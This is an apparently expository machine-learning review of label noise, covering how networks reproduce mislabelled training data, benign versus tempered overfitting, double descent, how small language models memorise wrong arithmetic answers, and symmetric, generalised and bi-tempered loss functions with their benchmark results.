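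The simplest classifier that reproduces label noise on new data is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph. If 30% of the cats in the training set have a wrong label, about 30% of new cats will have a mislabelled cat as their nearest neighbour. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of their conjecture for this rule. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. The network has to be able to distinguish the affected group. A plain fully connected network, which can't reliably tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, didn't confine its errors to cats. The network also has to have fitted the noise, so one whose training was stopped early didn't reproduce it.

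They also conjecture that two such networks, trained on separate samples, agree with each other about as often as either agrees with the test labels. If 30% of cats are mislabelled in the test set as well as the training set, the networks would agree on 58% of cats (0.7² + 0.3²), as they would if their errors were independent. This suggests that different networks misclassify different cats, and that averaging several networks would correct some of these errors.

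### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

More data may help even a model that fits every label. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies training methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows without limit. Let R* be the lowest possible error and K the number of classes.

| Overfitting | Test error as the data grow | Example |
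|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches R* | Certain smoothing methods that give nearby points enormous weight |
| Tempered | Settles between R* and 1 − 1/K | The nearest-neighbour rule |
| Catastrophic | Reaches 1 − 1/K, as bad as guessing | Fitting n points with a polynomial that has just enough terms |

(When the task is to predict a number, the catastrophic case is an error that grows without limit.)

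With two classes and 30% of labels flipped, copying the label of the nearest training example gives an error of about 30%, however many examples there are. A majority vote among the 11 nearest neighbours is wrong only about 8% of the time, and if the number of neighbours grows slowly with the data, the error falls to the lowest possible level. But the vote no longer reproduces every training label. Benign overfitting is surprising because the model fits every error and still approaches the best possible predictions.

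Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this can happen in a linear model that predicts a number. Among all the weights that fit the training data perfectly, they take the smallest. Up to constant factors, label noise of variance σ² then adds an error of

σ² · (k/n + n/R)

where n is the number of examples, k is the number of directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and R is the effective number of remaining directions, in which they vary little. With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and 100,000 equally unimportant ones, the bracket comes to 0.02. With only 2,000 unimportant directions it is 0.51. Each error in the labels has to go somewhere in the weights, and it does least harm when it is spread thinly over many directions that hardly affect a new prediction. The unimportant directions must also contribute little variance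 in total, or they drown out the real pattern.

These conditions are hard to meet. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that benign overfitting in linear regression generally disappears when the true relationship isn't linear. Mallinar and colleagues add that many of the positive results require the number of dimensions to grow with the number of examples, whereas in a real task the number of dimensions stays fixed as people collect more data.

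In kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between inputs and approximates the behaviour of very wide networks, the effect of fitting every noisy label depends on the kernel's eigenvalues. These measure how readily the method fits different patterns, ranked from easiest to hardest. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−α), with α above 1, overfitting is tempered, and with enough data the mean squared error settles at ασ², where the noise variance σ² is the minimum possible error. For the common Laplace kernel, α is (d + 1)/d for data with d dimensions, so the excess error is σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions. If the eigenvalues fall much faster, as they do with a Gaussian kernel, overfitting is catastrophic, and the error grows without limit as data are added. A fixed penalty on large weights makes the method benign, meaning that its error approaches the minimum,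 but it then no longer fits every label. The derivation of these results relies on approximations from physics that aren't fully rigorous, though simulations matched it closely.

Their experiments put fully fitted neural networks in the tempered class. On photographs of the house numbers 0 and 1, as the data grew, the test error of these networks approached a roughly linear relationship with label noise, rising about one percentage point for each extra point of flipped labels, as Nakkiran and Bansal's finding would predict. Networks whose training was stopped at the best moment approached zero error despite sizeable noise. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, fully fitted networks failed to learn it perfectly from slightly noisy labels.

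The datasets were of moderate size, so these results don't directly cover the largest models. *Deep lifts* (2026) provides a more recent theoretical result that agrees with them. Its error bound for networks that fit corrupted data levels off at a value proportional to the share of corrupted labels, instead of falling to zero.

### The error peak where a model can barely fit its data

Making the model larger while the training set stays fixed can raise the test error and then lower it again. Researchers call this double descent. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training label.

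Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Take n examples with p independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and choose the smallest weights that fit best. The extra error caused by label noise is σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. For 100 examples:

| Number of features | Extra error from label noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 σ² |
| 90 | 10 σ² |
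| 98 | 98 σ² |
| 102 | 100 σ² |
| 110 | 11 σ² |
| 200 | 1.0 σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.1 σ² |

With about as many features as examples, essentially one set of weights fits the data, and it may need huge values to pass through every error. With far more features, many sets of weights fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest. Every entry is a multiple of σ², so doubling the noise variance doubles this part of the error at every size, and without noise it vanishes. (Beyond 100 features there is another source of error, because the data no longer determine all the weights.)

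Neural networks show a similar pattern. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) compares networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% and 20% of the labels randomised. The peak grew with the noise and moved towards larger networks, since wrong labels take more capacity to fit. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a peak on CIFAR-100 even without added noise, and concludes that the complexity of the dataset matters. That is plausible, but the original CIFAR-100 labels may well contain errors.

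In Liu and Lu's experiments, stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks, so a penalty meant to limit overfitting can bring a large model closer to the peak. Test error can also recover late in a single long run, but it isn't safe to count on this. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), it recovered in only one of the networks, after that network had fitted both the correct and the wrong labels.

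### How harmless is overfitting in large networks?

Double descent doesn't establish that large networks overfit harmlessly, though it is the best argument for that view. Liu and Lu found that, past the threshold, larger networks were at least as accurate on clean test data as smaller ones, even though they had fitted all the noise. But the smaller networks had also fitted the noise, so it could still have harmed the larger ones. Average accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one class. In the cat experiment, the network got almost a third of cats wrong, but these errors would be easy to overlook because they amounted to only about 3% of all images.

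Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only each network's top choice, so their results don't show how confident it was in its mistakes. Fully minimising cross-entropy pushes confidence on the training set towards certainty. If that carries over to new cats, the network will be almost certain about every one and wrong on 30% of them. Liu and Lu's results look more reassuring, because held-out log loss was lower for larger networks past the threshold. They interpreted this as better-placed confidence, but log loss also falls when accuracy rises, and they didn't measure calibration error separately. They also used weight decay, which stops the logits from growing indefinitely. So their evidence doesn't show that a large network can fit wrong labels without becoming overconfident.

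A model that memorises a wrong label can also make errors on inputs close to the mislabelled example. In a few dimensions, overfitting is benign only if the model's predictions jump to the wrong label at the mislabelled point and return to the right one almost immediately, in a spike so narrow that hardly any new inputs fall inside it. Large image networks seem to behave differently. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* finds that the loss becomes flatter around each training point as networks grow past the threshold. If the loss is flat and close to zero around a mislabelled photograph, slightly altered versions of that photograph get the wrong label as well.

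This matters when new inputs resemble old ones, as in the RVL-CDIP document collection, where more than a third of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set. A network could have a low average error there and still be confidently wrong about almost every near-copy of a mislabelled page. Direct measurements are scarce. Arpit and colleagues probably came closest when they counted held-out images whose predicted class flips after an imperceptible change to the pixels. Such images became much more common as a network moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise. But they tested held-out images in general, not specifically those that resemble mislabelled examples.

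### How language models store wrong answers

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about where networks store memorised examples. Some evidence points to the last layers and some to neurons scattered throughout the network. If a network stored each wrong answer in a separate place, developers could perhaps find and delete it.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025, *Reason to Rote*) trained small language models to add four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training sums, 5% had a wrong answer that differed from the correct one in every digit. The models first learned to add. By step 4,000 they gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although they had not been trained on the correct answers to those sums. After step 5,000 they began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end of training they had memorised almost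 all the wrong answers and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues read off a provisional answer after each of the model's four layers. For sums with memorised errors, the digit after the third layer was correct about half the time and matched the memorised error about 10% of the time. After the last layer, it was almost always the memorised error. The model therefore computes at least part of the real sum and then replaces the result with the memorised error.

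The most influential neuron for the memorised error 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct sum is 7564) normally responds strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorisation it still generally did so, but its activation on this one sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. Many small adjustments like this one combine to produce the wrong answer. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activations, the models lost much of their memorisation of the errors but still solved new sums.

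A second task showed that memorised answers can depend on the reasoning they contradict. The models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require identifying the mentor first. Erasing the mentor's identity from the model's internal state hurt correct reasoning most, but it also substantially weakened recall of memorised wrong answers, which don't logically need that step. Methods that try to remove memorised errors may therefore damage the reasoning those errors depend on.

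Liu and Lu found that a network trained on noisy labels can contain the correct rule even when it answers new problems poorly. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition with 80% of the labels wrong, and the networks did poorly on new sums. But the weights of each neuron followed a wave-like pattern, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, test accuracy became nearly perfect. This is less surprising given that, with 113 possible answers, the correct one still appeared 20% of the time and each wrong one only 0.7%. The filter also relies on a known mathematical solution to modular addition. A more general method, which separated neurons that carry the rule from those that carry the noise, improved accuracy by much less.

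Du and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch, with noise rates of at most 10%. They expect that the models' ability to solve new problems would eventually collapse at higher noise rates, and they leave open whether larger, pretrained models store wrong answers in the same way.

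## Losses that tolerate label noise, and why they learn slowly

Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients for labels to which the model gives the lowest probability, and late in training many of those labels are wrong. Robust losses reduce those gradients. The main theorem behind them shows that uniform noise doesn't change which model is best if the loss meets a simple condition. But models trained with losses that meet this condition often learn slowly. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so a network trained with one of these losses can still memorise wrong labels.

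### A condition that makes uniform noise harmless

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values over all K labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the model f predicts for an input x:

Σₖ L(f(x), k) = C

Suppose the noise is uniform with rate η. An example then keeps its true label y with probability 1 − η and gets each of the other labels with probability η/(K−1), so its expected loss is

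(1 − η) · L(f(x), y) + η/(K−1) · Σₖ≠y L(f(x), k)

If the loss is symmetric, the sum over the wrong labels is just C − L(f(x), y). Substituting this and averaging over all inputs gives

R_noisy(f) = ηC/(K−1) + (1 − ηK/(K−1)) · R(f)

where R(f) is the expected loss on the true labels. The first term is the same for every model. The factor in front of R(f) is positive as long as η is below 1 − 1/K. Noise therefore only shifts and rescales the expected loss, and the model that minimises it on the true labels also minimises it on the noisy ones. With ten classes the limit is a noise rate of 90%, at which every label is equally likely and the labels carry no information.

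Mean absolute error meets the condition. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label (1 for the given label, 0 for the rest), which equals 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the given label. Adding up the losses for all K possible labels gives 2K − 2, whatever the model predicts. In the example with ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the noisy loss is 0.8 + 0.556 · R(f). A model that gives "cat" 100% for every clear photograph of a cat has a noisy loss of 0.8, and no model can get a lower loss on unlimited data.

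Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition. Its sum over the ten labels is 23 if the model gives every class 10%, but 82 if the model gives "cat" 99.9% and splits the rest evenly among the other nine classes. Uniform noise therefore penalizes confident predictions, which is why the best prediction under cross-entropy was only 60% "cat".

Ghosh and colleagues compared the losses on two image datasets and four text datasets. With 60% uniform noise on handwritten digits, networks trained with cross-entropy classified 58.9% of clean test images correctly, against 98.0% with mean absolute error. On RCV1, a collection of news stories in 50 classes, cross-entropy was more accurate with clean labels (91.3% against 87.3%), but with the same noise its accuracy fell to 79.1%, while that of mean absolute error fell only to 86.4%. Squared error, which has an upper limit but isn't symmetric, reached 97.7%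 on the noisy digits, so much of the benefit on that dataset may come from limiting the loss on any one example.

### When the errors favour particular labels

For noise that isn't uniform, Ghosh and colleagues need stricter conditions. If the noise rate varies from input to input but the errors are still spread evenly over the other classes, the theorem holds only if the best model has zero loss on the true labels. For mean absolute error, this means giving the true label a probability of 100% on every input, which is impossible when some inputs are ambiguous. If the best achievable loss is instead ρ, the model trained on noisy labels has a clean loss of at most

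ρ / (1 − Kη_max/(K−1))

where η_max is the highest noise rate of any input. With ten classes and a highest rate of 80%, that is nine times ρ.

Class-dependent noise requires zero loss too, and also a limit of C/(K−1) on the loss for any one label, which mean absolute error satisfies. The main requirement is that every class keeps its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one. To see why, write η_y for the noise rate of class y and η_yk for the chance that it receives label k. The expected loss on an example is then

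(1 − η_y) · C − Σₖ≠y (1 − η_y − η_yk) · L(f(x), k)

If every bracket is positive, the model minimizes its expected loss by making its loss on each wrong label as large as possible, which means giving those labels no probability. If annotators label 60% of memos as "letter" and the rest correctly, the bracket for "letter" is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The model's expected loss on a memo is then lower if it predicts "letter" with certainty (0.8) than if it predicts "memo" with certainty (1.2).

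So when the most frequent given label is wrong, a symmetric loss makes matters worse in one respect. Cross-entropy would at least leave 40% on "memo", whereas mean absolute error is lowest when the model is certain of "letter". Changing the loss can't solve this, because the labels would look the same if most of those pages really were letters. (A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them, but that is outside information.)

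Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, tested this situation by moving 60% of the labels in some CIFAR-10 classes to a different class. All nine losses they tried ended between 49% and 68%, with cross-entropy at 64.9% and mean absolute error at 65.4%.

Below that threshold, mean absolute error can work even when its conditions probably don't hold. Ghosh and colleagues trained on digits with class-dependent noise, where the correct label was still the most common one in each class, and measured 97.1% accuracy with mean absolute error and 57.8% with cross-entropy.

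### Why the same losses learn slowly

If a loss depends only on p, the probability of the given label, its gradient with respect to that label's logit is the derivative of the loss with respect to p, multiplied by p(1 − p). For cross-entropy, the derivative is −1/p, which cancels the factor p and gives a gradient of magnitude 1 − p. For mean absolute error, the derivative is −2, so the magnitude is 2p(1 − p).

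Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed in 2018, lies between the two:

L = (1 − p^q)/q

The generalized cross-entropy loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model assigns to the labeled class. It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it is half the mean absolute error. Its gradient with respect to the labeled class's logit has magnitude p^q(1 − p).

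| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | Generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Under mean absolute error, a wrong label to which the network assigns a probability of 1% influences training only as much as one correct label at 99%, whereas under cross-entropy it has the influence of about a hundred. But a label can have a low probability because it is wrong, because the photograph is unusual, or because the network has barely started training. Noise-tolerant losses of this kind depend only on the label's probability, so a correct label at 1% has as little influence as a wrong one.

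When there are many classes, almost every label looks like an error at the start of training, because an untrained network gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. At that probability, mean absolute error produces a gradient on the label's logit that is 5 times smaller than cross-entropy's with 10 classes, 50 times smaller with 100 and 500 times smaller with 1,000. A larger step size doesn't easily fix this, because the gradient from mean absolute error grows 250-fold as the label's probability rises from 0.1% to 50%, so a step size that suits the start would be far too large later.

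Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, showed how much this matters by training with clean labels. On CIFAR-10, mean absolute error gave 91.9% test accuracy, only a point below cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 it gave 9.9%, against 71.0% for cross-entropy. The network had enough capacity, since it fitted nearly the whole training set with cross-entropy, but with mean absolute error it classified only 10.3% of the training images correctly. The usual schedule had reduced the step size to almost zero before the network had learned much. On subsets of WebVision, a collection of images scraped from the web, mean absolute error scored 0.50% with 200 classes and 0.25% with 400, the same as random guessing.

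Ou and Zhang also explain how such a loss can separate right labels from wrong ones when it depends only on p. Correctly labelled examples of a class share features, so their probabilities rise together early in training. Under mean absolute error, the push on an example grows as its probability rises towards 50%, so the loss amplifies this early learning. Meanwhile, the probabilities of wrong labels fall, and their push shrinks further.

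On CIFAR-10 with uniform label noise, mean absolute error gave correctly labelled examples 3.2 to 3.6 times the average weight of mislabelled ones. For cross-entropy, the ratio was between 0.39 and 0.77. With the errors of real annotators, the ratio for mean absolute error was only 1.3, as one would expect if people mostly mislabel pictures that do look like the wrong class.

### Compromises between robustness and speed

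Most later losses are designed to keep some of the robustness of mean absolute error without its slow start. Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted average of cross-entropy and mean absolute error. Its name comes from an added term in which the label and the prediction swap places, and it isn't symmetric in the sense of the theorem. If mean absolute error is written as 1 − p and given weight q, the push is (1 − q + qp)(1 − p). At equal weights, a label that the model gives a 1% probability still gets a push of 0.50, so a wrong label keeps about half the push it has under cross-entropy.

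Any positive loss with a finite sum over the labels becomes symmetric if one divides it by that sum. Normalised cross-entropy does this:

L = ln p_y / Σₖ ln pₖ

The values now add up to 1 for every prediction, but the loss can get close to zero without the model learning much. With ten classes, the loss is 0.1 for an untrained model. If a model splits its probability equally between cat and dog and gives the other eight classes one in a million each, the loss is 0.006, although the model still can't tell a cat from a dog. In Ou and Zhang's experiments, normalised cross-entropy reached only 29.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100.

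Normalised cross-entropy has its strongest gradients at the start of training and mean absolute error has them later, so the two losses complement each other. Both are symmetric, so their sum is too. Models trained with the two combined reached 68.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, compared with 29.7% and 9.9% when the losses were used separately.

Asymmetric losses relax the condition itself. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, give the definition: if one label has a larger weight than any other, the weighted sum of the losses must be lowest when the model gives that label 100%. Symmetric losses are a special case. Because the definition concerns the heaviest label, these losses tolerate any noise that leaves the correct label the most frequent one for each input, and fail when it doesn't. One example is asymmetric generalised cross-entropy,

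L = [(a + 1)^q − (a + p)^q]/q

with a above zero. Its push is p(a + p)^(q−1)(1 − p), which still shrinks in proportion to p when p is small, so this loss can have the same slow start.

Slow learning isn't an unavoidable price of symmetry, however. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, make a loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all labels. For cross-entropy, the logarithm of the softmax denominator cancels out and leaves the unhinged loss:

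L = −z_y + (1/K) Σₖ zₖ

This loss is linear in the logits, so the size of its gradient on the given label's logit is always 1 − 1/K. A wrong label therefore has the same influence as a correct one, and the majority label wins. Under mild assumptions, Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that this is the only convex symmetric loss. However, it has no lower limit, so they have to normalise the logits to stop them growing without end. It also uses no softmax, so the scores aren't probabilities.

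When all logits are equal, cross-entropy has the same gradient as the unhinged loss. Cross-entropy therefore behaves like a symmetric loss at the start of training, but loses this property as the predictions become more confident. This is consistent with the early-learning phase seen under cross-entropy.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues ran most of these losses side by side. Their α-MAE loss mixes the unhinged loss with mean absolute error.

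| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 77.3% | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| Mean absolute error | 88.8% | 84.3% | 16.7% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 93.5% | 74.3% | 61.4% | 56.4% | 40.2% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 93.0% | 87.9% | 76.4% | 48.4% | 44.9% |
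| Normalised cross-entropy with mean absolute error | 90.9% | 86.0% | 68.2% | 58.0% | 42.5% |
| Normalised cross-entropy with an asymmetric loss | 91.1% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 59.7% | 44.9% |
| Unhinged | 93.0% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 59.9% | 42.6% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 42.0% |

Nearly every robust loss helps under uniform noise, and α-MAE loses only three points on clean CIFAR-100 and gains 18 on the noisy version. But none of the robust losses beats cross-entropy in the last column.

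That last result depends heavily on the training schedule. The table comes from runs that lowered the step size gradually. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead kept it constant for 95% of training and then cut it to a tenth, accuracy with the unhinged loss rose from 42.6% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100 with class-dependent noise, while cross-entropy reached only 49.1%. Accuracy with generalised cross-entropy rose from 56.4% to 64.1% under uniform noise. These changes are as large as most of the differences between losses, so a developer can't infer much about how losses will rank under one schedule from their ranking under another.

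Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, plain cross-entropy scores 58%, 66%, 70% and 82% in four papers, including Liu and colleagues' work on early-learning regularisation.

### Sharpening the predictions instead of changing the loss

If a model could only output certainty in one class, almost any loss would be symmetric, because the sum over all labels would be the same for every prediction. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Softmax*, approximate this by changing the softmax. Their method computes the usual probabilities, adds a number m to the largest one, and divides everything by m + 1. With m = 9, the probabilities of 66.5% for cat, 24.5% for dog and 9.0% for fish become 96.7%, 2.5% and 0.9%. The distance between the output and complete certainty is at most

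ε = √(1 − 1/K)/(m + 1)

so a developer can make it as small as desired.

They prove that the harm from noise then shrinks with ε, if the best model has zero loss and correct labels are the most frequent. The proof also requires the loss, summed over all labels, to change little when the output changes little. Plain cross-entropy violates this because it grows without limit as a label's predicted probability approaches zero, so the guarantee covers it only if the software caps the loss.

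If the given label is already the model's top choice, the size of the gradient drops from 1 − p, its value under ordinary cross-entropy, to p(1 − p)/(p + m), which is close to zero for large m. Otherwise, the gradient is the same as under cross-entropy. The method therefore stops the model from becoming ever more certain of labels it has already fitted, which Wang and colleagues compare to a soft form of early stopping. But it doesn't protect a correct prediction against a wrong label that contradicts it.

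In practice they combine the modified cross-entropy with mean absolute error, using weights of 0.01 and 5 in one CIFAR-10 setting. The sharpening still contributes a lot. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, the combination reached 37.0% accuracy without sharpening and 59.2% with m = 10,000. For class-dependent noise at the same rate, m = 100 was better (48.5% against 40.4%), and m = 100,000 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. The best m depends on the kind of noise, which a developer often doesn't know.

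The gains are smaller on datasets with natural errors. The combination scored 71.3% on WebVision, against 66.1% for cross-entropy, and 69.9% on the Clothing1M product photographs, against 67.4%. Generalised cross-entropy, by then seven years old, scored 69.0% on Clothing1M.

### Helping a robust loss get started

Staats and colleagues address the slow start by adding a constant to the logit of the given label before the softmax during training. They choose this logit bias so that an untrained network assigns the given label a probability of about 15% on average, however many classes there are. The bias is 0.5 for 10 classes, 3.0 for 100 and 5.2 for 1,000. With 1,000 classes and equal logits, it raises the probability of the given label from 0.1% to 15%, and the size of the mean absolute error gradient with respect to that label's logit from 0.002 to 0.26.

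On clean CIFAR-100, the bias raised the accuracy of mean absolute error from 6.8% to 76.5%, slightly above cross-entropy's 75.9%. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, the bias raised accuracy from 74.1% to 87.3%. But a bias large enough to start learning with 100 classes also lets wrong labels influence training again. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, the calculated bias of 3.0 gave 44.2%, below cross-entropy's 46.5%. Halving the bias gave 55.7%, and generalised cross-entropy without any bias gave 61.2%.

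The hardest test was WebVision with all 1,000 classes. Several losses that had worked well on the CIFAR datasets learned almost nothing there.

| Loss | Original settings | Adjusted | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.6% | – | – |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 13.3% | 64.9% | Recalculated q |
| Normalised cross-entropy with an asymmetric loss | 7.5% | 63.9% | Recalculated parameters |
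| Normalised focal loss with mean absolute error | 1.0% | 62.3% | Shrinking logit bias |
| Mean absolute error with a fixed logit bias | 58.7% | 62.7% | Shrinking logit bias |

(The focal loss is a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right.)

Developers remove a fixed bias at test time, when the label is unknown, and the network's confidence then drops sharply. A network that has learned to give a label 95% probability with a bias of 5.2 gives the same label only about 9% without it. Staats and colleagues therefore reduced the bias during training.

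Even then, mean absolute error only matched cross-entropy. Lowering q in generalised cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.48 gave the best result, 2.3 points above cross-entropy. This change makes the initial gradient with 1,000 classes about as strong as it had been with 100. A loss with two temperatures reached 63.6% without any adjustment.

Ou and Zhang tried essentially the same bias, which shifts the curve relating the push to the logit gap, and compared it with stretching that curve. Stretching worked better. With mean absolute error on WebVision with 400 classes, the shift gave 47.3% accuracy and the stretch 71.9%, compared with 70.2% for cross-entropy. They argue that the shift makes the push start sooner but also fade too early, so the network stops learning from correct labels before it has fitted them properly. This may also be why a fixed bias left Staats and colleagues' network underconfident.

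### What the theorem leaves out

The noise-tolerance theorem compares expected losses on unlimited data, where no model can memorise anything. On a finite training set with 40% uniform noise, a model that classifies every photograph correctly has an average absolute error of about 0.8, while one that has memorised every given label has an error of zero. The memorising model therefore has the lowest training loss, as it does under cross-entropy.

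Ghosh and colleagues bound the extra error for finite data by ε/(1 − ηK/(K−1)), where ε shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the VC dimension. The VC dimension is roughly the largest number of inputs for which a type of model can fit every possible labelling. Since image networks can fit random labels on all of CIFAR-10, their VC dimension is probably at least about as large as the training set, in which case the bound guarantees nothing useful.

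In Olmin and Lindsten's experiment on handwritten digits, networks that had already memorised the errors under cross-entropy stayed overfitted when trained with mean absolute error. These networks had a lower training loss than the accurate ones trained from random weights, so Olmin and Lindsten conclude that the accurate networks were stuck in local minima. If so, those networks were accurate because their optimisation was incomplete, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

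They also question whether the theorem gives any reason to prefer a robust loss, since with unlimited data and uniform noise, the model's top prediction is also correct under cross-entropy. The practical advantage of robust losses must then come mostly from the path training takes, as Ou and Zhang's account of the gradients suggests.

Nor does tolerance to noise extend to the probabilities. Olmin and Lindsten prove that minimising a symmetric loss doesn't in general give calibrated predictions. With two classes, mean absolute error is lowest when the model gives 100% to whichever class is more likely. This suits a clear photograph of a cat, for which cross-entropy would stop at 60%. But if 70% of the patients with a certain scan have a disease, the model reports certainty for all of them and is wrong about 30%, even if every label is correct. (The distortion is worse for text, where many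 next words are acceptable.)

Researchers disagree about how well symmetric losses resist memorisation in practice. The most favourable evidence comes from Patel and Sastry's *Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Their symmetric loss compares the logarithm of the given label's probability with the average logarithm for the other classes, adding a constant inside each logarithm to keep the loss finite. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% or 40% uniform noise, the network's accuracy on the given training labels levelled off at about its clean-data accuracy minus the noise rate, as if the wrong labels had not influenced it. At every epoch, its predictions matched the true labels more often than the given ones. The same networks trained with cross-entropy also matched the true labels more often at first, but later fitted almost every given label.

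On MNIST, Ou and Zhang found that even models trained with mean absolute error eventually overfitted the noisy labels when the step size was kept constant and training ran longer. They could also make cross-entropy look robust just by raising or lowering its step size.

More recent losses have the same problem. Hu and Ma trained models on CIFAR-100 with generalised cross-entropy and with a combination of normalised cross-entropy and an asymmetric loss, and tracked test accuracy under five kinds of label noise, including real annotators' mistakes. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell in several settings. They attribute this to gradual overfitting. A fall suggests overfitting, but accuracy could also level off because the loss no longer produces much gradient on hard examples.

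These findings are compatible if robust losses delay memorisation without preventing it. Suppose that only a wrong label's own gradient changes the gap between its logit and the rest, with a step size of 1. Cross-entropy then needs 6 steps to raise the label's probability from 1% to 50%, and 10 steps if it starts at 0.01%. Mean absolute error needs about 55 and about 5,000. A network trained with mean absolute error that quickly becomes confident in the true class can therefore take a very long time to fit a wrong label. However, the wrong label's gradient never reaches zero, and it soon exceeds that of a well-learned correct label. A wrong label at 1% has ten times the gradient of a correct label at 99.9%.

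Patel and Sastry trained for 100 to 200 epochs on tasks with ten classes, and in the CIFAR-10 runs they reduced the step size during training. One of those networks finished with steps less than a hundredth of their original size. Steps that small may simply have ended training, in effect, before the network could fit the wrong labels.

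## Losses that use temperature, fixed or set for each example

The gradient of cross-entropy depends on the model's probabilities, and a temperature changes those probabilities without changing which class is most probable. A temperature inside the loss can therefore control how much each label influences training. The bi-tempered loss uses the same two temperatures for every example in a dataset. A later family of losses can set a separate temperature for each example, which is meant to give labels that are probably wrong less influence than reliable ones.

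### Two temperatures in one loss

Amid, Warmuth and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences*, replaced both of the functions that make up cross-entropy, the logarithm in the loss and the exponential in the softmax. Each replacement has a parameter t, which they call a temperature, although it changes the shape of the function and doesn't divide the logits:

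log_t(x) = (x^(1−t) − 1)/(1 − t)

exp_t(x) = [1 + (1 − t)x]₊^(1/(1−t))

The plus sign means that a negative value inside the brackets is replaced with zero. The two functions are inverses, and they become the ordinary logarithm and exponential as t approaches 1. The bi-tempered loss uses the tempered logarithm with temperature t₁ below 1 and the tempered exponential with temperature t₂ above 1.

The first temperature, t₁, limits the loss. As the probability p of the given label approaches zero, −ln p grows without bound, but −log_t₁(p) rises only to 1/(1 − t₁), which is 1.25 for t₁ = 0.2. This part of the loss is generalised cross-entropy with q = 1 − t₁.

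The second temperature, t₂, gives the probabilities heavy tails. The tempered softmax assigns class k the probability exp_t₂(zₖ − s), where s is the number, found by numerical search, that makes the probabilities add up to one. As a class's logit falls further below the largest one, its probability shrinks exponentially under the ordinary softmax, but much more slowly when t₂ is above 1. If two classes have logits that differ by 10, the ordinary softmax gives the higher one 99.995%, and the tempered softmax with t₂ = 4 gives it 69%. If the label is the other class, the loss (with t₁ = 1) is 1.2 instead of 10. The tempered softmax reaches 90% confidence at a logit gap of 333, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary one.

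For a given label y, the complete loss is

L = −log_t₁(p_y) − (1 − Σₖ pₖ^(2−t₁))/(2 − t₁)

An earlier version, from *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* (Amid and Warmuth, 2017), lacks the second term, so its probabilities are distorted. With unlimited data, its best prediction is proportional to the label frequencies raised to the power 1/t₁. If 70% of the patients with a certain scan have a disease and t₁ is 0.5, the model predicts 84%. The second term makes the loss proper, meaning its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the label frequencies, so the model predicts 70% in the same example.

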